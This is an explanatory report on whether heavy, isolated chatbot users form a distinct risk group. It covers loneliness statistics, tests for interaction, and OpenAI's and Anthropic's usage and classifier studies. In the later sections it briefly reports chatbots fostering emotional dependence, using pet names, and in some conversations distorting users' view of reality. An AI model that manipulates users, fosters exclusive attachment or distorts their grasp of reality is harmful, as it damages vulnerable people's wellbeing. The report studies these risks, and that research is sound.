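# Are Heavy, Isolated Users of Conversational AI a Distinct Risk Population?

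## What would make heavy, isolated users a distinct risk group

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations by text or voice, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. Some of the heaviest users have few people to talk to. It is an open question whether these users form a distinct risk group. Harm might instead be spread widely across users, result from loneliness that began before they used a chatbot, or depend more on what people use chatbots for than on how much they use them.

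Averages can hide a harm confined to a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a post written with the MIT Media Lab, notes that the effects of emotional use on a small group may not show in platform-wide trends. But a rule aimed at a few people can miss a widespread harm. If a company limited its most isolated heavy users while moderate use did a little damage to millions, most of the damage would continue. Some existing rules do not try to identify isolated users. California's SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, to take a break. That requirement depends on age and duration, regardless of whether the user is isolated.

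### Chatbots and companionship

A companion chatbot is one that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or character. Replika and the characters on Character.AI are examples. The line between these and general assistants is not firm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separates "companion-first" systems from "assistant-first" ones that people may repurpose for emotional support. SB 243 disregards marketing and defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes bots that serve only for customer service or technical help, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. ChatGPT could well meet it. Oregon and Washington have since passed their own companion chatbot laws,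 which take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

Companionship use means using any chatbot for company, affection or emotional support, whatever its maker built it for. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured it among Character.AI users in three ways: the main purpose each person picked from a list, the words each person used to describe their most-used chatbot, and the share of donated chat sessions that a language model classed as companionship. Companionship use is hard to observe because these measures can disagree. For example, someone who picks "entertainment" from the list but describes the chatbot as a friend is a companionship user by the second measure but not the first.

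### Loneliness and isolation

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants. Social isolation is having few relationships or little contact with other people, whether or not it causes distress. The World Health Organization makes the same distinction in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025). People can experience either one without the other. *Quality over Quantity*, a paper on daily social contact, notes that some people feel lonely in constant company, while others have limited contact and do not feel lonely. *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection*, in reviewing research on dementia, points out that people who live alone are not necessarily isolated, since they may have frequent and supportive contact with others.

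Measures of isolation differ in what they count. The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measures how often a person is in touch with family and friends and how much support they offer. A score of 12 or lower commonly marks a risk of isolation. Zhang and colleagues adapted only two of its questions, about how many relatives and how many friends the person feels at ease with and can talk to about private matters. These questions count confidants, so someone who spends every day among colleagues but confides in nobody would score as low as someone with no social contact.

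A person who feels lonely despite having many social contacts and a person who is content with very few could both spend four hours a day with a chatbot, but there is no reason to expect them to face the same risks. Evidence about lonely users therefore does not automatically apply to isolated ones, though studies often conflate the two.

### Heavy use

Heavy use means use near the top of a stated distribution of time or messages, but the cut-off differs by study. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, drew its "power users" from Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature for spoken conversation. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any single day entered the group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. In a separate experiment, the same researchers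 divided participants into tenths by usage and compared them. The top tenth was defined only relative to the other participants, so a heavy user in the experiment might be an ordinary user on the platform.

If heavy use is defined by a fixed number of minutes, the number of people above the threshold grows or shrinks as habits change. Counting visits ignores their length, so ten one-minute visits count the same as ten one-hour visits.

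Another measure is interaction intensity, a survey score for how far chatbot use is built into daily life. Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs from a scale for Facebook use. One of its seven items measures time per day, one measures the number of chatbots a person talks to, and the other five cover emotional connection and daily routine. A person who spends twenty minutes each night with a character they feel close to may therefore outscore a programmer who keeps an assistant open all afternoon. Because the score includes emotional connection, some of any link between intensity and emotional dependence may come from similar questions in the two measures.

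### Dependence and problematic use

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for emotional stability and being distressed without it. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. The one Phang and colleagues used draws heavily on ideas about human relationships, covering intense longing for a partner and impaired autonomy, among other things.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define problematic use as a pattern of engagement that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. Its signs include preoccupation, loss of control and withdrawal. The concept comes from questionnaires on problematic internet use, smartphone use and gaming, which took their criteria from diagnostic frameworks for substance and behavioral disorders. A high score on such a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, and scores from different studies are not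 always comparable. For example, Suh and colleagues left out two of the eleven items in the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, added one of their own and changed the range of answers, so no published cut-off applies to their results.

Neither term means the same as heavy use. Someone may spend six hours a day with a chatbot for work and stop without difficulty. Suh and colleagues cite the researcher Kardefelt-Winther, who warned, before ChatGPT existed, against treating frequent use of a technology as a problem when the person keeps control of it and daily life does not suffer.

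### Four tests

Four tests apply to the claim that heavy, isolated users are a distinct risk group: (1) they have a higher risk of a stated harm than other users; (2) heavy use and isolation together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects; (3) the group accounts for a large share of the total harm; and (4) their use contributes to the harm, so changing that use would reduce it. All four tests have to concern the same harm, because the group might meet them for emotional dependence but not for self-harm.

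Higher risk is the easiest of these to show, but it establishes the least, because isolated people may be worse off in many ways whether or not they use chatbots. It can also turn up by chance. A researcher who is free to try the top 10%, 5% and 1% of users against several thresholds for isolation will probably find some pairing that looks bad. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to writing up research results, cautions against looking for effects in subgroups when the overall result shows little or none, and says it is better to specify subgroups beforehand. That caution is hard to apply here, because a harm confined to a small group would barely change the overall result. The best solution is to fix the cut-offs for use and isolation in advance.

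To illustrate the test of joint risk with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of users who are neither heavy nor isolated come to some harm over a year, compared with 4% of heavy users who are not isolated and 6% of isolated people who use chatbots lightly. Heavy use is then associated with 2 extra percentage points of risk, and isolation with 4. If these excesses simply add, people with both should have a risk of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8%. An observed 8% would therefore show no extra joint risk, even though it is four times the baseline. An observed 15% would leave 7 percentage points that the separate effects do not explain.

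VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), write the general form as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where p₁₁ is the risk with both factors present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the risks with only one of them, and p₀₀ is the risk with neither. A result above zero means that the two factors together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate increases. With the invented figures, the result is 15 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 7.

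Researchers can also multiply the two effects. Heavy use doubles the baseline risk of 2% and isolation triples it, so multiplication predicts a risk of 12% for people with both. An observed risk of 15% would exceed both predictions, but 10% would exceed the sum and fall short of the product, so a researcher who adds and one who multiplies could report opposite results from the same data. VanderWeele and Knol give lung cancer figures that show this pattern. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos and 4.5% for smokers exposed to asbestos. Addition predicts about 1.5% for the last group and multiplication about 5.8%, so the observed risk falls between the two.

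The additive scale, which compares the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects, is better for deciding whom to help. In the invented figures, if isolated heavy users have a risk of exactly 12% and heavy use is a cause, bringing 1,000 of them down to light use would prevent 60 cases. Doing the same for 1,000 heavy users who are not isolated would prevent 20. The risk ratio is two in both groups, so it doesn't show this difference. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) note that recent work favors the additive scale, though testing for a departure from multiplication remains common. A report of "no interaction" on the multiplicative scale needs translating into absolute risks before it counts as evidence against treating isolated heavy users as a distinct risk group.

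Psychologists usually call it moderation when the link between two things is stronger or weaker for some people than for others. The joint test depends on which variables a study examines. A study may find that intensity of use moderates the link between companionship use and wellbeing without showing whether heavy use is worse for isolated people.

The group's share of the harm depends on its size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of 100,000 users are heavy users and 20% are isolated, with no link between the two.

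| Users | People | Risk | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither heavy nor isolated | 72,000 | 2% | 1,440 |
| Heavy only | 8,000 | 4% | 320 |
| Isolated only | 18,000 | 6% | 1,080 |
| Heavy and isolated | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.14% | 3,140 |

The people at by far the highest risk account for fewer than one in ten cases, while those at the lowest risk account for nearly half. Epidemiologists call this pattern the prevention paradox. The highest-risk group's share depends strongly on how much heavy use and isolation overlap, and it would rise to about 22% if half of the heavy users were isolated. Counting cases also ignores severity, so a group with a tenth of the cases could have most of the deaths.

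The same figures show how an average can obscure harm to a small group. Had the risk for heavy, isolated users been 8%, the overall rate would have been 3.00% instead of 3.14%. A survey of 1,000 users would include about 20 such users, and even a large extra joint risk would add only one or two cases among them.

The pattern in the table could arise even if chatbots caused no harm. If depression leads people both to withdraw from friends and to talk to chatbots at night, depressed people would be concentrated in the group with both factors, and that group's risk could be 15% even if the chatbots had no effect. Statistical interaction does not settle the matter because, as *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* points out, it supports only limited inferences about causes. To determine whether chatbot use contributes to the risk, we would need to know what would happen to the same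 people if they used the chatbot less or differently. Suh and colleagues, for example, distinguish how often people use AI from whether they use it to manage feelings or to get tasks done. If the harm comes from the purpose of use, a cap on minutes would not address its cause.

A group that passes every test except this last one is still worth finding, because its members need some kind of help, but limiting their chatbot use would not provide it. If use does contribute to harm but adds about the same risk for everyone, the group fails the joint test, and the remedy is to change the product for all users.

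### Rival explanations

Several accounts could explain a high rate of harm among heavy, isolated users. On the displacement account, chatbot use replaces contact with people, so heavy use partly causes their isolation and cutting back would help. On the social compensation account, people with little human contact turn to the chatbot as a substitute. Taking it away would leave them worse off if it helps them, but if it doesn't, they have lost little besides time.

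Selection means that people who were already worse off become heavy users, so their heavy use is a sign of a problem it did not cause. The remaining possibility is that chatbots affect all users, and heavy, isolated users stand out only because they started at higher risk or used chatbots more.

Isolation and heavy use may each contribute to the other. Someone lonely may turn to a chatbot for comfort, see friends less as a result, and grow lonelier. Phang and colleagues note that it is difficult to distinguish a model that pushes a user toward emotional use from one that enables a wish the user already had. A one-time survey also can't show whether a person's isolation or heavy use came first.

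## How common loneliness and isolation are, and who turns to chatbots for company

About one person in six worldwide feels lonely, according to the 2025 report of WHO's Commission on Social Connection. WHO's plain-language summary of the report, *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), dates the data to 2014–2023. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so most of the data predate the wide use of conversational AI. Many lonely users were probably lonely before they started using chatbots.

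Loneliness is most common among young people, with 17–21% of those aged 13 to 29 reporting it and the highest rates among teenagers. About 24% of people in low-income countries feel lonely, compared with about 11% in high-income ones. Data on isolation are sparser and older. WHO estimates that isolation affects up to one in three older adults (based on studies from 1990 to 2022) and about one in four adolescents (2003 to 2018). By these estimates, older people are at least as isolated as teenagers, but they report less loneliness.

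Other surveys give different numbers, largely because their questions differ. The polling company Gallup counts people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that 18% of Americans, and 25% of American men aged 15 to 34, were lonely by that measure. The median for young men across the 38 OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, was 15%. In a global Gallup survey covered in ConsumerAffairs' *Gallup survey finds global ‘loneliness epidemic’*, 24% of people described themselves as very or fairly lonely. *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026) gives a rate for young adults more than twice WHO's.

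Even the age pattern depends partly on whether people answer by telephone or online. The Global Flourishing survey of 2022–2024 used both methods, and Blanchflower (2025) found that wellbeing rose with age among people who answered online but fell with age among those who answered by telephone. In the EU Loneliness Survey of 2022, which ran online, the young were the loneliest age group in 26 of 27 countries. People may admit more on a web form than to an interviewer, or the two methods may reach different kinds of people. Either explanation makes it less certain that the young are the loneliest.

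### Passing and lasting loneliness

Someone who tells Gallup they felt lonely yesterday may simply have had a bad day. Loneliness after a breakup, a move or a bereavement usually fades, as WHO notes, but it becomes a serious threat to health when it lasts a long time. Separating lasting from passing loneliness could greatly change estimates of how many people are lonely. Social Justice Ireland's *Reframing Loneliness as a Public Health Issue* cites the 2023 Healthy Ireland Survey, in which 3.9% of people felt lonely often or always, 9.9% some of the time and 12.1% occasionally. Counting only the first group gives a loneliness rate of 4%, while counting all three gives 26%. These answers measure how often people feel lonely, not how long it has lasted, so researchers have to ask the same people again months or years later to find chronic loneliness.

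A person who spends hours with a chatbot in the weeks after a breakup may give the same answers in a one-time survey as someone who has been lonely for three years. The first person will probably feel better in a few months whatever they do, and without a comparison group, researchers could wrongly attribute the recovery to the chatbot.

It is not clear that loneliness is rising. WHO acknowledges that experts disagree about the trend. Its figure pools ten years of data, so it cannot show a trend, and Gallup began tracking loneliness worldwide only in 2023. WHO's range for the young and the rate that Parker reports come from two surveys with different methods, so they cannot establish the steep increase that comparing them would suggest. Blanchflower does regard the poor mental health of the young as new, but notes that it shows up especially in self-reports.

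### Two scales, two groups of people

Researchers who want more than a single question often use the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People mark how often each of 20 statements applies to them, and the researcher adds up the answers. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, gives "I have nobody to talk to" and "I cannot tolerate being so alone" as examples. Both statements record how a person feels about their situation without using the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves.

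The Lubben scale measures isolation by counting people, with three questions about relatives and three about friends. One question is how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month. None covers whether the person would like more company. An answer of nobody scores 0, one person scores 1, two people score 2, and the points rise to 5 for nine or more, so totals range from 0 to 30. Someone who answers "one" to every question scores 6, well within the range that commonly marks a risk of isolation.

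The loneliness scale measures a feeling and the isolation scale counts contacts, so their scores agree only loosely. Holt-Lunstad, Smith and colleagues (2015) point out in *Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality* that studies often find no significant correlation between the two. Bennett describes a British study that identified about 4,500 people who were lonely, isolated or both. Only about 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious lack of contact. Those proportions mean that fewer than one in six of the lonely people were isolated. If chatbot users are similar, and a company screened for loneliness to find isolated users, at least five of every six people it picked would not be isolated.

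### Isolation, loneliness and early death

Holt-Lunstad and colleagues also produced the best-known estimates of how isolation affects health. They pooled 70 studies that measured isolation, loneliness or living alone and then tracked deaths over an average of seven years. *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral*, a later paper on finding isolated older people, puts the total at about 3.4 million participants. The results are odds ratios, which are the odds of dying in one group divided by the odds in the other.

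| Measure | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after fullest adjustment | 95% confidence interval, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.06–1.56 |
| Loneliness | 1.49 | 1.26 | 1.04–1.53 |
| Living alone | 1.51 | 1.32 | 1.14–1.53 |

Adjustment here means accounting statistically for differences such as age, smoking and existing illness. About a quarter of the participants died. If 25% of well-connected people die, an odds ratio of 1.29 implies that about 30% of isolated people do, so their risk of death is about a fifth higher. People often read 1.29 as a 29% higher risk, but odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when deaths are common.

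The three adjusted estimates are too close to rank. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, a more recent meta-analysis of older adults, found a wider spread, with a 35% higher likelihood of death for isolation, 21% for living alone and 14% for loneliness. Neither analysis's averages give the risk for people who are both lonely and isolated. Only three of the 70 studies in Holt-Lunstad and colleagues' 2015 analysis measured loneliness alongside isolation or living alone. That analysis also excluded studies of deaths by suicide or accident, so its estimates do not measure suicide risk, one of the gravest harms at issue with chatbots.

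The main objection to a causal reading is that illness can cause isolation. Someone with heart failure may stop going out, lose touch with friends and then die of heart failure. *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral* defends the causal reading on the grounds that the studies measured social connection before counting deaths, and that the analysis excluded people with severe or terminal disease. But only some of the studies excluded them, and 37% of the studies followed patients with a medical condition. Before adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.82 among patients recruited in medical settings and 1.34 among apparently healthy people. That gap disappeared after full adjustment, but adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured.

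*Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared adults who had a recorded diagnosis of loneliness with similar adults who did not. Survival differed by 1.6 percentage points after one year and 2.8 after five, so more than half of the five-year gap opened in the first year. This is a further reason to suspect that illness explains some of the link between loneliness and death, because one would expect an early gap if doctors tend to record loneliness in people who are already seriously ill.

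Genetic studies offer another way to check whether loneliness and isolation cause illness. Mendelian randomization uses inherited variants that make people slightly more prone to a trait. Illness cannot change these variants, so reverse causation is less of a problem. *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions* followed 489,741 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database, for a median of 12.5 years. Isolated people had a 28% higher death rate after adjustment, but isolation was not linked to most of the conditions, and the genetic analysis gave little support for a causal effect. *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* combined genetic analysis with comparisons between siblings, who share much of their upbringing. It found evidence that both loneliness and isolation worsen mental health and wellbeing. It found no evidence that they affect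 specific physical illnesses, but could not rule out an effect.

WHO links loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year. If poor health accounts for much of the association, ending loneliness would prevent fewer deaths than that. The evidence for psychological harm is stronger. It is also more relevant here, because most of the harms researchers look for in chatbot users are psychological.

Isolation may also do little damage above a certain level of contact. *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, a long-running study in the Norwegian city of Tromsø, found that moderately isolated people had a risk of death between those of the least and most isolated. It also cites UK Biobank findings of a threshold at about one visit a month from family and friends. If researchers set the cut-off for isolation well above that level of contact, they would group people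 at risk with many who are not, making any extra risk from heavy chatbot use among the most isolated harder to detect.

### Who uses AI as a companion

In the summer of 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives or something else explained the link.

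According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, and young people who answer online surveys may well use AI more than their peers do. But the survey covered both AI use and friendship, so it is still possible to work out how far the two groups could overlap.

Across the 16 countries, a median of 93% had a close friend whom they saw in person, leaving about 7% without one. Even if all of that 7% used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did (7 ÷ 33 ≈ 21%). Roughly four in five companionship users or more therefore had a close in-person friend. This estimate is rough because it treats a median across countries as a figure for a single population, but the error would have to be large for most companionship users to lack such a friend.

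However, a person with one close friend and no relatives to turn to would still count as isolated on the Lubben scale. Only 41% of Gallup's respondents rated their in-person friendships as high in closeness and support, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the survey. WHO's broader estimate that one adolescent in four is isolated allows for more overlap between isolated people and companionship users. At that rate, isolated people could form half of all companionship users only if 66% of them used AI this way, three times the 22% rate among everyone else. That is possible, but nothing in the published Gallup results points to a difference that large.

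Most lonely people are not heavy companionship users either. Gallup's 33% combines light and heavy users. If heavy users are the top tenth of that group by time, they make up 3.3% of all young people. If 20% of young people are lonely, near the top of WHO's range, and every heavy user is among them, heavy users would still be only one in six lonely young people. That share would be higher under a wider definition of heavy use and lower if some heavy users are not lonely.

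These limits concern only the size of the groups, so the few people who are both isolated and heavy users could still face a much higher risk than anyone else. Gallup found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Those with no close friends, online or in person, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for how well they got on with their parents. The most isolated young people may therefore have fewer adults who would notice if their chatbot use became a problem.

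A second survey of young people found a similar rate of use. Young Life, a Christian youth organization, polled adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, and Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to than certain friends or family members. These users evidently had people they could have talked to but preferred a machine for some subjects.

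Adults may differ, since most surveys find them less lonely than the young. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, cites a finding that 48.7% of people with self-reported mental health concerns had used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, for mental health support. That rate can't be applied to adults in general, and it counts people who asked once for coping advice along with those who talk to a chatbot every night. Grohol also describes a study of young American adults by Willoughby and colleagues, who found that romantic use of chatbots was not concentrated in any identifiable demographic group. If so, age, sex or income would be a poor guide to who these users are.

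### An earlier argument about the internet

Researchers had a similar dispute about the internet in the 1990s. In *Internet Paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one or two years online. Participants used the internet largely to communicate, yet those who used it more talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became somewhat lonelier and more depressed.

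In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut and colleagues followed up with the original participants and found that the harmful effects had mostly faded. They also followed a new group of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, among whom internet use was generally associated with better wellbeing and more social involvement. But while extraverts and people with plenty of social support tended to do better the more they used the internet, introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

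That last result is the closest early parallel to the claim about heavy, isolated chatbot users, since the same activity had opposite associations depending on how much support a person already had. One likely reason the early harms faded is that more of people's friends and relatives came online, so time on the internet increasingly meant time with them. The parallel is limited because time with a companion chatbot does not become time with friends, even if those friends use one too.

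Later research has paid more attention to what people do online. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,600 young adults that Bennett describes, those who spent more total time watching television, gaming or online were lonelier. Facebook and Instagram use was unrelated to loneliness, while use of WhatsApp, which is mainly for messaging people one knows, was associated with less. In a review of loneliness and social internet use that Grohol summarizes, Nowland and colleagues concluded that online contact can lead people back to human company, but that some people who find others threatening use it to avoid them and become more isolated over time.

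## What platform records show about the heaviest users

Companies that run chatbots can measure use directly instead of relying on what people remember or choose to report, but they know much less about their users' lives. OpenAI's usage records don't include how many friends someone has, so the company can use them to identify who uses ChatGPT heavily and who writes about loneliness, but not who is isolated.

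### How OpenAI studied its heaviest voice users

In late 2024, Phang and colleagues began tracking power users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and a control group chosen at random from voice users. They chose voice because they expected live speech to encourage emotional use more than typing does.

Users counted as power users if they ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on a single day, so the group included people who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day and people who did so once. Only about half of them used ChatGPT on 14 or more days during about three months of tracking, though some entered the group late and had less time to do so. According to OpenAI, the study also excluded anyone who reported being under 18, so it left out most teenagers, who have the highest rates of loneliness in WHO's data.

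In mid-November 2024, OpenAI used a pop-up on the ChatGPT website to invite both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions. It received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Power users also expected to be a little more upset if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed.

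The survey may have missed some of the difference between the groups. People chose whether to answer, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Someone who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone would not have seen the questions.

### How the classifiers work

Phang and colleagues used automatic classifiers to study conversations without having people read them. Each classifier is a written question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or comfort from the assistant, or whether the assistant calls the user by a pet name. A language model answers each question with yes, no or unsure.

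The researchers used 25 classifiers in two layers. Five broad ones check for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other 20 check for specific signs: 12 in the user's messages, six in the assistant's replies and two in exchanges between them. A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has been triggered, which saves computing because most conversations contain little emotion. The instructions tell the model to ignore fiction that the user wants help writing. For each user, the researchers then calculated the share of conversations that triggered each classifier.

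The classifiers detect wording, which is an imperfect guide to a person's situation. The loneliness classifier detects language that suggests isolation or emotional loneliness. It would miss an isolated person who asks ChatGPT only about football, and might flag someone with many friends after a breakup.

Long conversations are also more likely to produce false alarms. In one version of the method, the model checks each message separately, and one flagged message is enough to label the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200, a 10-message conversation has about a 5% chance of a false label, and a 100-message conversation has about a 39% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could appear more emotional than other users even if they were not.

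Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this on data from a 28-day experiment in the same project. Suppose that a conversation gives the classifier N messages to check and that it flags m of them. The corrected score is the chance that K messages drawn at random would include at least one flagged message:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When K is 10, a conversation with one flagged message in 100 scores 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to other people's, but the overall pattern remained. In the platform study, the model processed each conversation as a whole, so errors on separate messages didn't add up, but longer conversations still gave it more chances to make an error.

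### Emotional use among heavy users

On average, power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and they triggered a few, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. But power users differed from one another much more than the two groups did. Phang and colleagues took the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English and ranked them by how often they triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier rarely, for example in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few of them did so in more than half of their conversations.

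The people in that top tenth had the most emotional conversations, but they did not necessarily talk to ChatGPT the most. Which 600 people are in this group also depends on the classifier, because each one produces its own ranking. For example, someone whose chatbot constantly uses pet names may never mention being lonely.

Most of these very heavy voice users showed little sign of emotional use, and the amount of use alone would not identify those who did. Phang and colleagues also concluded that total time spent with ChatGPT predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they found. Both can be true because a factor can predict well on average but identify individuals poorly. Suppose 5% of ordinary users and 10% of heavy users are emotionally attached to a chatbot. Heavy users would have twice the risk, but a company that treated every heavy user as attached would be wrong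 about 90% of them.

Among the roughly 400 power users who answered the survey and held most of their conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the classifiers for affection and support-seeking. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect a real difference in how people relate to the chatbot. Asking heavy users how they see ChatGPT might identify the emotionally engaged ones better than a more precise count of their messages would.

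These results may not apply beyond adults who spoke to ChatGPT in English in late 2024. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. If so, emotional use is probably rarer among people who type to ChatGPT for hours. It could be far more common on a companion chatbot, where emotional conversation is the main purpose.

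### Changes over three months

Phang and colleagues also looked for changes over time. For each user with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to the daily figures. The line was flat or falling for most users and rising for a small group.

If heavy use steadily increased emotional involvement in most people, most of the lines should have risen. But tracking began only after a person reached the top 1,000, so the researchers would have missed any earlier increase. Lines could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, because people who entered the study at an emotional peak would probably have calmed down anyway.

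The people whose emotional use increased matter most to the claim that heavy use is harmful. OpenAI had too little information about them to tell whether the chatbot's behavior or events in their lives caused the increase.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates of distress

A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people across all of ChatGPT showed signs of severe distress or attachment in a given week. The post gives no total number of users, so the head counts below are based on the 700 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published about a month earlier.

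| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 700 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 0.01% |

If ChatGPT had already reached 800 million weekly users by late October, the counts would be about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. With 700 million users, between 1.05 million and 2.59 million people would have shown at least one of these signs.

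Emotional attachment is the category closest to the concern about isolated heavy users. OpenAI looks for signs that a person is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is narrower than companionship use, so someone who enjoys chatting with ChatGPT every evening but also sees friends should not meet the definition. However, the system can assess a person's relationships only from what they write.

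When a problem is this rare, even a few mistakes can greatly change the estimate. If 500 of a million users show signs of severe distress, a system that finds 80% of them would correctly flag 400. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would add about 1,000 false alarms. The estimated rate would then be 0.14%, almost three times the true 0.05%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would bring the estimate down to about 0.05%. OpenAI makes the same general point, comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases. It does not publish the error rates others would need to correct its estimates.

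The estimate of users in distress could also be too low, because it would not include people who never tell ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts.

Weekly figures also do not show whether the same people appear each time. If the same 0.15% of users show heightened attachment every week, the total over a year is still 0.15%, a small group with a lasting problem. If different users do so each week, the total could approach 52 × 0.15% = 7.8% of a stable user base, with each person going through one bad week. Only the first group would look much like a distinct risk population. OpenAI would need to follow the same users over time to tell which is the case.

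The estimates do not show whether the flagged people are heavy users, either. If people with signs of attachment sent an average number of messages, they would account for 0.15% of all messages, and the 0.03% of messages that show attachment would be one in five of theirs. If they sent ten times the average, those messages would be one in 50 of theirs. The published figures are consistent with both cases.

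OpenAI's figures also can't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people in a group of 700 million would have suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms even if they didn't use it.

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. It found markers of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. It also estimated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them (0.076%) would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This rate is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania. The Claude estimate counts conversations that might mislead someone, while OpenAI's counts people who show possible symptoms, so the similarity between the two numbers is probably a coincidence.

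### How much chatbot use is personal

Ordinary personal conversation is a small part of what people do with general assistants, and severe distress is much rarer still. The largest study of ChatGPT use is a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages in the study concerned relationships and personal reflection, or about 48 million a day at 2.5 billion daily messages, and 0.4% involved games or role-play.

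Euronews (2025) described the 1.9% of messages as related to companionship or social-emotional issues, but the category covers relationships and personal reflection, so it could also include someone asking how to apologize to a sister. The figure therefore doesn't measure companionship specifically. The same study also sorted messages into "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing". According to OpenAI, Expressing, which usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play, made up 11% of use. That is almost six times the 1.9% figure because the categories measure different things.

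Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and found that 2.9% were "affective", a category that covered relationship advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude's training discourages romantic and sexual role-play, and Anthropic warns that platforms built for role-play or companionship may have very different patterns.

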